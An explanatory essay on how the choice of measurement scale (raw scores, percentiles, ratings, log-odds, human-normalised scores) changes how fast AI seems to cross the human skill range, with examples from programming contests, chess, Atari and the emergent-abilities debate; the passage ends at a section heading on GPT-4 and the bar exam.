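# How percentiles, ratings and raw scores change the apparent speed of AI progress through the human skill range

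## What it means to time AI's passage through the human range

The speed of AI progress through the human skill range is measured by the time AI systems take, on some task, to get from the level of a weak human performer to the level of the best one. In *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’*, Grace (2015) asked how long AI as a whole will take to get from minimum-wage competence to the competence of an AI researcher. A short passage would leave people little time to prepare between the arrival of useful AI and the arrival of AI that outperforms everyone.

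How fast AI appears to move through the human range depends on the scale used to measure it. *CodeElo* (Quan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested more than thirty language models on 387 problems from Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests. OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o solved 9.3% of the problems on the first try, and QwQ-32B-Preview, an Alibaba model that reasons at length before answering, solved 18.6%. Measured by problems solved, progress looks slow, because the better model is only about nine percentage points ahead and still fails at about four problems in five. Progress looks fast when the models are ranked among the site's human contestants, where the same step runs from the 22nd percentile to the 64th. It looks moderate on the site's rating scale, where the step goes from 668 to 1,261 and the hardest problems are rated about 3,500.

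Percentiles can also make progress look slower than raw scores do. In *LiveCodeBench Pro*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with harder problems. OpenAI's o3-mini solved 17% of the medium-difficulty problems and its stronger o4-mini-high solved 54%, but their standing among human contestants rose only from the top 4.9% to the top 1.5%. The rating rose by 339 points, to 2,116. On the easy problems, the gain was under six percentage points. Neither model solved any of the hard problems, so that measure showed no progress.

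### Scores, landmarks and the human range

A raw score is the number or share of problems that a system gets right. A percentile is the share of a stated comparison group, here the people who enter Codeforces contests, that scores below a given result. A rating is a number estimated from contest results, and the difference between two ratings predicts who will win. The best-known rating system is Elo, which is used in chess.

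The human range on a task runs from a stated weak human level to the best human level. A landmark is a fixed level of human performance, such as that of the median contestant or the champion, and a crossing happens when AI performance passes a landmark or moves through the whole range. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), by the research group AI Impacts, put the range at Elo ratings from about 800, a beginner's level, to 2,882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014. A program was playing at about 800 by 1957, and the program Rybka reached 2,902 in 2006. AI Impacts therefore counted 49 years for the crossing, though whether that is slow depends on what an Elo point measures.

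Both ends of a human range are chosen, and the lower end is less clearly defined. A commenter on Grace's essay objected that much of the gap between a chess beginner and a champion may come from training at chess. If so, the wide human range in chess is poor evidence that the range of general intelligence is wide, and the long crossing in chess is poor evidence that a general AI will take long. The 49-year figure would still be correct for chess, but the objection means that a crossing time is uninformative unless we know whose performance marks each end.

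### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The standard vocabulary for comparing scales comes from *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946). The paper describes measurement as assigning numerals to things according to rules, and it sorts scales by how much the numerals can be altered before the scale no longer serves its purpose.

An ordinal scale ranks results but does not show how far apart they are. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals. On an interval scale, equal differences stand for equal amounts of the thing measured. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense.

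Temperature can be measured on an ordinal, interval or ratio scale. Someone who sorts bowls of water by touch, from coldest to hottest, has an ordinal scale. Celsius is an interval scale because the step from 10 to 20 degrees is the same amount of warming as the step from 20 to 30. The two steps are also equal in Fahrenheit, where the readings are 50, 68 and 86. But 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10, because the zero is a convention. Kelvin is a ratio scale because it starts at absolute zero, so it gives a meaningful ratio between those two temperatures, about 293 to 283, or roughly 1.04.

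An order-preserving rescaling keeps every ranking the same but may alter the gaps between scores. Squaring a set of positive scores is one example, and taking their logarithms is another. Stevens used such rescalings as a test: if a scale still serves its purpose after someone squares or cubes all its values, it is not an interval scale. Squaring the scores in a league table of AI models leaves the ranking unchanged, but a claim that the newest model was "a bigger jump than the last one" may no longer hold.

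A table that Stevens published in 1959, reproduced in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, lists raw test scores as ordinal, alongside mineral hardness and street numbers. Yet twenty right answers are twice as many as ten. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, explains that a score is a ratio scale of itself, but people usually care about the skill behind it. Someone who gets six out of ten on a maths test is not 50% better at maths than someone who gets four. The higher score is still fair evidence of the better mathematician, so scores can rank people by skill even where the gaps between scores don't match the gaps in skill.

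According to Lewis, claims that AI is improving exponentially or stalling are about the size of gaps, so they need an interval scale. Two popular summaries of AI progress show how the shape of the curve otherwise depends on the scale chosen. Progress is nearly a straight line on a capability index, which fits a single number to a model's scores on many benchmarks, but exponential on a chart of time horizons, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. Lewis regards the two as essentially the same picture with a stretched vertical axis.

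The choice of scale has limits. As Lewis concedes, people can often rank the gaps between levels of capability as well as the levels themselves, and nobody would seriously propose measuring AI by the 250th power of a capability index. But even among ordinary scales, progress looks steady on some and not on others.

### What rescaling leaves unchanged

*Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) restates Stevens's rule that one should use only statistics that come out the same on every legitimate version of the scale. Applied to the timing of AI progress, the rule sharply separates usable statistics from unusable ones, as an invented example shows. Suppose a weak human scores 10 on a 100-point test, the median contestant 30 and the best human 90, and AI improves by 20 points every two years. The last two columns rescale the same results, once into percentiles of an invented group of contestants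 and once by squaring each score and dividing by 100.

| Year | Landmark that AI reaches | Raw score | Percentile | Squared score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Weak human | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| 2012 | Median contestant | 30 | 50 | 9 |
| 2014 | None | 50 | 85 | 25 |
| 2016 | None | 70 | 97 | 49 |
| 2018 | Best human | 90 | 99.9 | 81 |

AI reaches the level of the weak human in 2010, the median contestant in 2012 and the best human in 2018 in every column. The time between landmarks is also the same in every column, with two years from weak to median and six from median to best. These periods can be compared as a ratio, so the second took three times as long as the first, because, as Stevens noted, periods of time form a ratio scale even though calendar dates form an interval scale.

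Rescaling does not change when the AI reaches a landmark, because it applies to the landmark's score as well as the AI's. Let s(t) be the AI's score at time t, h the landmark's score, and f the rescaling, which always turns a higher score into a higher number. Then s(t) is at least h exactly when f(s(t)) is at least f(h).

Almost everything else that people say about speed does change:

- **The slope.** AI gains a constant 10 points a year in raw score. Between 2012 and 2014 it gains 17.5 percentile points a year, and between 2016 and 2018 fewer than 1.5.
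- **The share of the range covered.** By 2014, AI has covered half of the human range in raw score, 85% of it in percentiles and 30% of it in squared score.
- **Speeding up or slowing down.** The raw scores rise steadily, the percentiles level off and the squared scores accelerate.
- **Forecasts from a straight line.** A forecaster in 2014 who extends the line through the last two results expects AI to match the best human within a year on the percentile column, in 2018 on the raw column and in 2021 on the squared one. The raw score gives the right answer only because the invented scores happen to rise in a straight line.

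When a raw score s(t) is rescaled by a function f, the slope on the new scale is f′(s) · s′(t), the local stretch of the rescaling times the old slope. That slope changes at the rate f″(s) · s′(t)² + f′(s) · s″(t). When raw progress is steady, s″(t) is zero, so any apparent acceleration comes entirely from the curvature of f. If f is a straight line, as between Celsius and Fahrenheit, f″ is zero too and the rescaling adds no curvature. It also preserves shares of the range and straight-line forecasts. An interval scale would guarantee all of this, because it allows only straight-line rescalings.

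When test results are far apart, the estimated date of a crossing can still depend on the scale. Suppose another landmark in the example stands at 20 points. In every column, AI passed it some time between the 2010 and 2012 tests. But a straight line between the two results puts the crossing at the start of 2011 on the raw scale and about three months earlier on the squared one. Stevens objected to the same practice in psychology, where linear interpolation of percentiles was customary. It is safe to state only the interval between the last test below the landmark and the first test at or above it.

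### Conditions

The argument assumes a single test. If two tests rank the same systems differently, no rescaling can convert scores on one into scores on the other. Zheng and colleagues found that o3-mini beat Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on easy problems, by 77.5% to 70.4%, but lost to it on medium ones, by 16.9% to 25.4%. Which model is further through the human range therefore depends on the problems, whatever units are used.

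Timing the passage also assumes that models are tested under one set of rules. OpenAI's o1-mini solved 27% of the problems that Quan and colleagues set when it had one try at each, and 40% when it had eight. If the landmark were a third of the problems, o1-mini would pass it with eight tries but not with one. The rules also matter when comparing ChatGPT-4o and QwQ. Their percentiles are their ratings converted to another scale, but their first-try scores measure something related but different, because the rating allows up to eight tries, deducts for failed ones and gives more credit for harder problems. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B solved slightly fewer problems on the first try than the smaller 14B version (6.0% against 6.8%) but earned a higher rating (575 against 424).

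Timing the crossing also requires a fixed rule for what counts as passing. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match under tournament conditions in 1997. AI Impacts dated the end of the crossing to Rybka in 2006 instead, because winning a match does not establish a higher rating. The crossing took 40 years if the match counts and 49 by AI Impacts' rule. Both figures are defensible, but a comparison between chess and another game should use the same rule for each.

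Ties at the top cause a different problem. Chen (2026), in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reported that a model from the Chinese company RedNote scored 42 out of 42 at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, a year after systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI scored 35. Seven of the 666 human contestants, all under 20, also got full marks in 2026, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. So AI drew level with the best contestants that year, but we can't tell from the scores whether it overtook them, because the maximum is 42 and any rescaling gives the same new number to everyone who reached it.

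Where these conditions hold, crossing times can be compared even when scores cannot. Go players are ranked in kyu, which count down as a player improves, and then in amateur and professional dan, which count up. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (AI Impacts, 2020) reports that AI took more than 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman play. We can compare that with the 49 years for chess without knowing how many Elo points a dan is worth.

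The last condition, that human and AI results are on the same scale, is the easiest to overlook. Quan and colleagues assumed that every model submits its answers within the first minute of a contest, so the models never lost points for time, as human contestants do. In chess, AI Impacts compared Rybka's 2,902 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list with Kasparov's 2,851 on the human list. If ratings on the two lists are not equivalent, the date of 2006 is wrong. The starting date is also uncertain, because it rests on a chart for which AI Impacts could find no source. Another unsourced chart puts a machine above 1,000 in about 1950, which would add about seven years to the crossing.

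## Raw scores: equal progress, unequal gains

A system that improves at a constant pace typically gains few raw-score points at first, many in the middle of the scale and few again near the top.

### Why steady progress traces an S-curve

Suppose a system solves every test item below its ability level and fails every item above it. Its score is then the share of items below that level, and each step of progress adds the items whose difficulty falls within that step. If a test has many items of medium difficulty and few very easy or very hard ones, steady progress raises the score slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, in an S-curve.

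Real systems also miss some easy items and solve some hard ones, so statisticians work with the chance of success. In the Rasch model, which dates from 1960, that chance depends only on the gap between ability θ and item difficulty b. Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CurveShift*, apply it to AI models in this form, where p is the chance of success:

log(p / (1 − p)) = θ − b

The left-hand side is the log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. It is zero at 50%, positive above and negative below. Solving for p gives p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)), which is an S-curve, so scores follow an S-curve even when all the items on a test are equally difficult. The table shows a hypothetical system that gains one log-odds unit a year on such a test.

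| Year | Log-odds | Share correct | Points gained | Share wrong | Fall in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 12% | – | 88% | – |
| 1 | −1 | 27% | 15 | 73% | 17% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 23 | 50% | 32% |
| 3 | 1 | 73% | 23 | 27% | 46% |
| 4 | 2 | 88% | 15 | 12% | 56% |
| 5 | 3 | 95% | 7 | 5% | 60% |

The yearly gain rises from 15 points to 23 and then falls to 7, even though AI improves by one log-odds unit every year. The slope of the curve at a score of p is p(1 − p), so one log-odds unit adds about 25 points around a score of 50%, 9 points around 90% and 1 point around 99%. AI takes two years to go from the weak human's score to the best human's whether those scores are 27% and 73% or 73% and 95%, but it gains 46 points in the first case and 22 in the second.

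### What log-odds repair and what they assume

Converting each score to log-odds turns the S-curve back into a straight line. It also lets us compare gains on easy and hard tests, because the difficulty b drops out when we subtract one system's log-odds from another's.

LiveCodeBench is a set of programming-contest problems. The 66 models that Meng and colleagues studied solved, on average, 83% of the easy problems, 45% of the medium ones and 18% of the hard ones. If a model with those scores gained one log-odds unit on every problem, it would reach 93%, 69% and 37%. These gains of 10, 24 and 19 points would look like a shift towards harder problems, even though the log-odds gain was the same at every difficulty.

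Meng and colleagues found this pattern in real data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI models can complete. A Rasch model with a single rising ability reproduced most of the apparent shift in recent gains towards longer tasks. On LiveCodeBench, a smaller effect remained after this correction. Models released after September 2024 did about 0.40 log-odds units better on hard problems than their easy and medium results predicted. That difference would raise a score of 18% to 25%, but would raise a score of 95% by less than two percentage points.

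Converting raw scores to log-odds requires assumptions that raw scores do not. It assumes that the curve is logistic, although other S-shaped curves can fit benchmark data just as well, as Lewis points out in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. It also assumes a floor of 0%, but guessing alone earns 25% on a four-option test. A system that scores 27% on such a test knows almost nothing, yet its log-odds are only one unit below those of a system that scores 50%.

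Spread-out item difficulties also distort measured progress. Suppose half the items on a test are three units below some midpoint and half are three units above it. A system that moves from one unit below the midpoint to one unit above raises its score from 45% to 55%. A second system moves from two units above the midpoint to four and raises its score from 63% to 87%. Both gained two units of ability, but the log-odds of the total score rose by 0.4 for the first and 1.3 for the second. Progress appears to stall in the middle because the test has no items near the midpoint. To remove this effect, an analyst has to model the items separately instead of converting the total score to log-odds.

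A perfect score has no log-odds because the formula divides by zero. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, fitted a capability scale to 4,605 benchmark scores and changed scores of exactly 0% to 0.1% and scores of exactly 100% to 99.9%. With that adjustment, going from 95% to 100% counts as about 4.0 log-odds units, but it would count as 1.7 if the adjustment were a full percentage point.

Zhu also found that the spacing between scores on a scale can change substantially even when the ranking barely does. Dropping six benchmarks that models may have seen in training left the ranking of models almost unchanged (rank correlation 0.998). But under two of Zhu's three statistical treatments, dropping them reduced the estimated yearly fall in quality-adjusted AI prices by 0.40 and 0.51 log units, from estimates of at most 0.89.

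Even a correct log-odds scale measures success at answering the questions, not the skill behind it. In Lewis's example of maths scores of six and four out of ten, the odds of a right answer differ by a factor of 2.25, but that factor is no better a measure of the gap in skill than the marks are.

### Accuracy against error rate

Raising accuracy from 90% to 95% halves the errors, while raising it from 50% to 55%, also a five-point gain, removes only a tenth of them. In the table above, the system's log-odds rise by the same amount every year, but the points gained shrink after year 3 while the yearly percentage reduction in errors keeps growing, from 17% to 60%. A writer can therefore accurately present the same results as a slowdown by plotting accuracy or as a speedup by quoting error reductions.

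Near the top of the scale, the error rate is often more informative than accuracy. A gain of one log-odds unit there removes close to 63% of the remaining errors, whether the system starts at 95% or at 99.5%. A chart of the error rate on a logarithmic axis therefore has nearly the same shape as a chart of log-odds. Near the bottom of the scale, the error rate barely changes, and a chart of accuracy on a logarithmic axis has nearly the same shape as the log-odds chart instead.

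A system's error rate also determines the length of task it can finish. If it gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task, it completes t steps with probability p^t. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to calculate the task length at which a system succeeds half the time, which is log(0.5) / log(p). That gives about 7 steps at 90% accuracy per step, 14 at 95% and 69 at 99%. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length, so gains on a benchmark of short questions can shrink while the length of task a system can finish grows exponentially.

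### All-or-nothing scores

The same formula shows how the scoring rule can change the shape of progress on a single test. For example, a ten-step task might earn a mark only if every step is right.

| Accuracy per step | Average steps wrong | Tasks fully right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.0 | 11% |
| 85% | 1.5 | 20% |
| 90% | 1.0 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |

From each row to the next, accuracy per step rises by five points and the average task contains half a mistake fewer, but the share of tasks fully right rises by 9 points, then 15, then 25. At lower accuracies, the whole-task score shows almost no progress. A system that gets half its steps right would get about one task in a thousand fully right, so it would most likely score zero on a test of 100 tasks, the same as a system that gets no steps right.

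The table assumes that each step succeeds or fails independently of the others. If a system instead got whole tasks entirely right or entirely wrong, 80% of steps right would mean 80% of tasks right, and the all-or-nothing rule would not change the score. Sinha and colleagues found that language models can do worse on long tasks than their accuracy on the first turn would predict. They gave models a dictionary of words with number values and asked them to look up a word each turn and add its value to a running total. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, yet fewer than half its runs were still free of errors by the fifteenth. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for the share to fall below half. When Sinha and colleagues planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, later accuracy fell further, except in models that reason at length before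 answering. Per-step accuracy on short tests can therefore overstate how well a model does on long ones.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued extensively about whether scoring rules produce sudden jumps in language models' performance. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Three-digit addition is a typical case. A model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) got 1% of sums right, one with 13 billion got 8% and one with 175 billion got 80% (recounted in Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*).

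Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), proposed that many such jumps come from the metric. Their explanation follows the same logic as the ten-step example. If the chance of getting each token right (a small chunk of text, such as a digit) rises smoothly with model size, the chance of getting a whole answer right stays near zero and then rises sharply.

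The first of three tests scored the same arithmetic answers from OpenAI's GPT-3 family in two ways. When answers had four or five digits, giving credit only for fully correct answers made scores jump as models grew, while counting the tokens that needed correcting showed smooth improvement. With more test problems, even the smallest model scored above chance on fully correct answers. Its apparent score of zero had come from using too few problems to catch its rare successes.

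Next they examined BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks. Two metrics accounted for over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on it, and both give either full marks or nothing. One requires an exact match with the target text, and the other requires the model to give the correct option the highest probability. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the truth. They also deliberately produced jumps in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any. The error in reproducing pictures fell gradually as the networks grew, but the number of pictures with an error below a chosen cut-off rose abruptly.

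Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that some reported emergent abilities were products of the analysis, not that such abilities are impossible. They also noted that the curves were based on few models. The GPT-3 family had four sizes, and the largest was 26 times the size of the next largest, so any change between those two would look sudden on a chart.

Berti and colleagues object that the smoother metric may be a worse measure of the skill. The sum of 4,237 and 5,487 is 9,724. A model that answers 2,724 gets nearly full credit because only one digit is wrong, but its answer is off by 7,000. The objection is fair and applies to partial credit generally, since a metric can be smooth because it rewards useless answers. Berti and colleagues add that scores on a few tasks in Wei's collection, such as modular arithmetic, jumped even with partial credit.

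Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained their own models and tested them throughout training. On MMLU, a four-option exam covering many school and professional subjects, accuracy stayed near 25%, the level of guessing, until the models' average error in predicting their training text fell below about 2.2, and then it climbed. The threshold remained when Du and colleagues replaced accuracy with the probability the model gave to the right answer, or with the Brier score. This is good evidence that some abilities start to improve only after a threshold, whatever the metric. It is weaker evidence for sudden leaps, because the climb after the threshold was gradual.

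A smooth metric can still be hard to predict. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), by Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, traces how multiple-choice scores are calculated from a model's probabilities. A model can give the right option more probability than its predecessor did and still get the question wrong, because a wrong option gained even more. On one science exam, the log-probability of the right answer tracked computing power closely for about 90% of questions. That share fell to about 40% once the calculation included the wrong options, and using the Brier score did not restore it.

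Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that jumps can come from random variation between training runs rather than from the metric. They trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their random starting values and tested them on sums longer than any in training. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, one of failures and one of successes. The chance of landing in the successful cluster grew gradually with size, but someone who trained only one model per size could see a sudden jump when the result moved from the failing cluster to the successful one. The clusters remained under a continuous measure of error. Zhao and colleagues saw the same split when they partly reset and retrained a small Alibaba model 80 times on text that included some exam questions.

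Later work has supported both sides. Berti and colleagues describe an analysis by Sun and Wang of thousands of public models, which found no sharp transition with size on any of twelve benchmarks. They also describe experiments by Gu and colleagues in which models' knowledge of facts did change sharply, even on a continuous measure. A 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all.

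A sudden rise in an all-or-nothing score is therefore weak evidence of sudden progress unless a finer measure of the same outputs also rises suddenly. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proves that a pass-or-fail score can flip while the underlying quantity changes in arbitrarily small steps. Most of this evidence plots performance against model size or training, so how abrupt a change looks in calendar time also depends on how often developers release new models and how much larger they make each one.

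### Human-normalised scores

Raw scores from different tests are hard to put on one chart, since one game may award 20 points and another a million. The usual remedy is to rescale each test so that random play, guessing or some starting score counts as zero and a human baseline as 100%. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* gives the formula for DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games from the screen image in 2015:

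normalised score = 100 × (program − random) / (human − random)

The human baseline here was a professional games tester. On any one game, the formula rescales scores linearly, so it doesn't bend the progress curve or change when an AI passes a given human score. But it does set which level of human play is labelled "human", and in Atari that choice determines whether an AI counts as having reached human level.

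*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) used the world record for each game as the benchmark instead of the tester's score. On the tester's scale, the median world record was about 4,400%. Rainbow, a leading program of the time, had a median of about 200% on that scale, which could be read as twice human ability. Measured against the records, its median was 4.2%, and it beat the record in two games.

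DeepMind's later program Agent57 beat the tester on all 57 games in the standard set, and its developers called the result superhuman. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) disputes that description, arguing that the proper comparison is with the record holders. The table takes the tester's scores from *Atari-5* (2022), and the records and Agent57's scores from *Learnable Behavior Control* (2023).

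| Game | Tester | Agent57 | World record | Agent57 if tester = 100% | Agent57 if record = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | 47,389 | 150,855 | 10,506,650 | 322% | 1.4% |
| Amidar | 1,720 | 29,660 | 104,159 | 1,730% | 28% |
| Alien | 7,128 | 297,638 | 251,916 | 4,310% | 118% |

Agent57 beat the tester in all 57 games and the human record in 18. If the human range extends up to the record, AI was still within it in most games, and the tester's score, defined as 100%, was near the bottom. In Asteroids, the record is about 225 times the tester's score, with both measured from random play.

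The 1.4% for Asteroids does not mean that Agent57 had 1.4% of the record holder's skill. Toromanoff and colleagues point out that people set the records over several hours of play, while researchers usually stopped a program's game after 30 minutes. In easy games such as Atlantis, a good program never dies, so its score grows with the time allowed and is six times higher after 30 minutes than after five. Part of the gap to the record therefore reflects the difference in playing time. When Toromanoff and colleagues removed the time limit, a retrained Rainbow reached 2.8% of the record in the median game, against 2.6% with a 30-minute limit, so playing time explained little of the typical gap.

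Averaging across games adds another distortion. Rainbow's median was 200% but its mean was 800%, because a few games with enormous scores dominated the mean. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still uses the tester's results as its human reference. In Pong, where a game ends at 21 points, a perfect score is only 118% of the tester's, while 322% in Asteroids covers almost none of the distance to the record.

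One widely reproduced kind of chart sets human performance on each benchmark at 0 and the first AI result at −100, then draws one rising line per benchmark. The steepness of each line depends on the starting gap, so the often much steeper lines for newer benchmarks don't by themselves show that AI now crosses the human range faster. Suppose the human baseline is 90% on two tests, and the first AI result was 80% on one and 10% on the other. A gain of five points moves the first line up by 50 units and the second by about 6. The chart does show when AI passed each baseline, but the slope mixes the speed of AI progress with how good AI already was when the benchmark appeared. A single baseline also cannot show how long AI took to get from the level of a weak human performer to that of the best.

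### When the points are what matters

Raw scores are still appropriate when the points themselves matter. If an office has 1,000 invoices to process, a system that improves from 50% to 55% handles 50 more of them, and so does one that improves from 90% to 95%. If each invoice is worth the same, so are the two improvements, and converting them to log-odds would obscure that. Medal cut-offs and pass marks are also set in points, so a raw score shows how far a system is from reaching them.

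A raw score is a suitable measure of progress if each point has the same value to the person using it. Lewis suggests two cases where it may not. An autopilot that succeeds 90% of the time may be as useless as one that succeeds 50% of the time, and all the value lies in the last fractions of a per cent, so the error rate is the better scale. A system that makes a scientific breakthrough on 1% of attempts may already be transformative, and a rise from 50% to 60% would matter much less than the first success.

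## Percentiles: the comparison group and the compressed top

To compute an AI system's percentile, an analyst chooses a comparison group, obtains the group's score distribution and finds the share of members who scored below the AI.

*Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* (2023) estimated where OpenAI's GPT-4 would rank among the 2023 candidates for JEE Advanced, the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. GPT-4 took only the questions without images and earned 49 of 229 marks, which is equivalent to about 77 of 360 if the other questions were equally hard. The top 20% of candidates began at about 70 marks and the top 10% at about 97, so GPT-4 was between the 80th and 90th percentiles with about a fifth of the marks. The 80th and 90th percentiles were about 27 marks apart, while the top ten percentile points covered the range from 97 marks to the maximum of 360.

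When many students get the same grade, that grade covers a range of percentiles. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives GPT-4 a 2 on AP English Language and Composition, an exam for American school students graded from 1 to 5, and lists its percentile as "14th - 44th". About 14% of students got a lower grade and another 30% got the same one. GPT-3.5, the previous model, also got a 2, so any improvement too small to reach a 3 would have left the percentile unchanged.

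### The density rule

How fast an AI's percentile rises depends on how many people are near its current level. When its score goes up a little, it overtakes only the people whose scores lie in that small interval. This gives a simple rule:

percentile speed = underlying speed × density of people at that level

Let G(s) be the share of the group that scores below s, and let g(s) be the slope of G, which is the density of scores at s. An AI that scores s(t) at time t, measured in years, has a percentile of 100 · G(s(t)). By the chain rule, its percentile rises by 100 · g(s(t)) · s′(t) points a year.

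Suppose skill follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), where about two thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average, and an AI gains one standard deviation a year. The AI's percentile rises at a rate of 40 points a year at the median, 18 at the 90th percentile, 2.7 at the 99th and 0.3 at the 99.9th.

| Year | Standard deviations from average | Percentile | Points gained | People still ahead, out of 8 billion |
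|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 2.3 | – | 7.8 billion |
| 1 | −1 | 15.9 | 13.6 | 6.7 billion |
| 2 | 0 | 50 | 34.1 | 4 billion |
| 3 | 1 | 84.1 | 34.1 | 1.3 billion |
| 4 | 2 | 97.7 | 13.6 | 180 million |
| 5 | 3 | 99.87 | 2.1 | 11 million |
| 6 | 4 | 99.997 | 0.13 | 250,000 |
| 7 | 5 | 99.99997 | 0.003 | 2,300 |
| 8 | 6 | 99.9999999 | 0.00003 | 8 |

The AI takes 3.3 years to go from the 5th percentile to the 95th, and anyone who watches only the percentile would think it had almost reached the top of the human range. Going from the 99th to the 99.99th takes 1.4 years but adds less than one point. The best of eight billion people would be about 6.3 standard deviations above average, while the 99th percentile is 2.3 above. The gap between them is 4.0 standard deviations, almost as large as the 4.7 between the 1st percentile and the 99th. An AI that starts at the 1st percentile needs 8.7 years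 to reach the best human, and its percentile rises by only about one point in the last four years.

The range of skill at the top also depends on the size of the comparison group. The best of 1,000 people would be only about 3.1 standard deviations above the mean, so the AI's percentile within that group stops rising soon after year 5, when the AI is better than all of them.

An analyst who knows the density can also divide the rate of percentile gain by it to recover the underlying speed. On a normal curve, a rise from the 50th percentile to the 60th is a quarter of a standard deviation, while a rise from the 89th to the 99th is 1.1 standard deviations. Both are gains of ten percentile points, but the second is more than four times as much progress.

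Counting the people still ahead of the AI distorts progress in the opposite direction, making steady progress appear to accelerate. Their number falls by a factor of 7 between years 3 and 4, and by a factor of almost 300 between years 7 and 8. An AI that goes from "better than all but one person in 44" to "better than all but one in 740", and a year later to "one in 32,000", is making the same steady progress that looks like a standstill in percentiles.

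### Normal curves, IQ and heavy tails

All these figures assume a normal distribution. We can check that assumption for scores on a particular test, but it is less clear whether the underlying skill is normally distributed, because the shape of a distribution depends on the scale. For example, squaring everyone's score turns a symmetrical bell curve into a lopsided one.

IQ-type tests are designed to produce normally distributed scores. The publisher typically gives the test to a sample of people chosen to represent the population, ranks their raw scores and assigns each rank the value it would have on a normal curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. An IQ is therefore a percentile converted to a scale that spreads out the extremes. Someone who outscores 84% of the sample gets 115, someone who outscores 97.7% gets 130 and someone who outscores 99.87% gets 145.

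Converting percentiles to IQ scores undoes the compression at the top, because the steps from 100 to 115 and from 130 to 145 are both one standard deviation. But the conversion itself makes these steps equal, and one might take twelve more right answers while the other takes three. With a sample of 2,000 people, the top rank corresponds to an IQ of about 149, and any higher score is an extrapolation. The top-ranked person out of eight billion would score about 195 regardless of their actual ability. So a chart on which an AI gains 15 IQ points a year shows how quickly it is moving up the human ranking, but is not evidence that its ability is growing by equal amounts.

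*The Best and the Rest* (O'Boyle and Aguinis, 2012) describes a similar practice in workplaces. Some appraisal systems made supervisors spread their ratings along a bell curve, and textbooks advised dropping or adjusting the data for employees whose sales were far above everyone else's. Such ratings follow a bell curve however the employees performed. O'Boyle and Aguinis therefore studied output and recognition instead, using 198 samples that covered 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. They concluded that performance fits a power law better than a bell curve. Extreme results are far more common under a power law. In the largest of their five studies, they counted the papers that 490,185 researchers had published in leading journals, and the power law fitted better in all 54 academic fields.

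A heavy tail makes the top of the human range longer. In one example, a power law, the least productive person produces one unit and the share of people who produce more than x units is 1/x². Output then rises from 1.4 units at the median to 10 at the 99th percentile, 100 at the 99.99th percentile and about 89,000 for the best of eight billion people. The table gives the years an AI would need to cross each stretch between these levels if its output doubled every year, next to the figures for the normal curve.

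| Stretch of the human range | Normal curve, one standard deviation a year | Power law, output doubling every year |
|---|---|---|
| Median to 99th percentile | 2.3 years | 2.8 years |
| 99th to 99.99th percentile | 1.4 years | 3.3 years |
| 99.99th percentile to best of 8 billion | 2.6 years | 9.8 years |

If the AI's output grew by a constant amount each year instead of doubling, going from 10 units to 100 would take ten times as long as rising from the bottom to the 99th percentile.

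A reply, *On the Distribution of Job Performance*, argues that the extreme results may come from the performance measures that O'Boyle and Aguinis chose. It lists seven conditions a measure must meet to support conclusions about the distribution of performance, including that it reflects behaviour and combines many behaviours. A related weakness is that the study of researchers includes only people with at least one paper in a leading journal, so the counts start at one and could hardly form the lower half of a bell curve. Comparing two curves also doesn't show whether the better-fitting one fits well.

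Both sides could be right, because small differences in skill can produce large differences in output. For example, a runner who is 1% faster may win most of the races. The distance AI must cover from the 99th percentile to the best human therefore depends on whether we measure skill or output. The heavy-tailed results are good evidence that the distance in output can be far longer than a normal curve implies, though not that it always is.

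### GPT-4 and the bar exam

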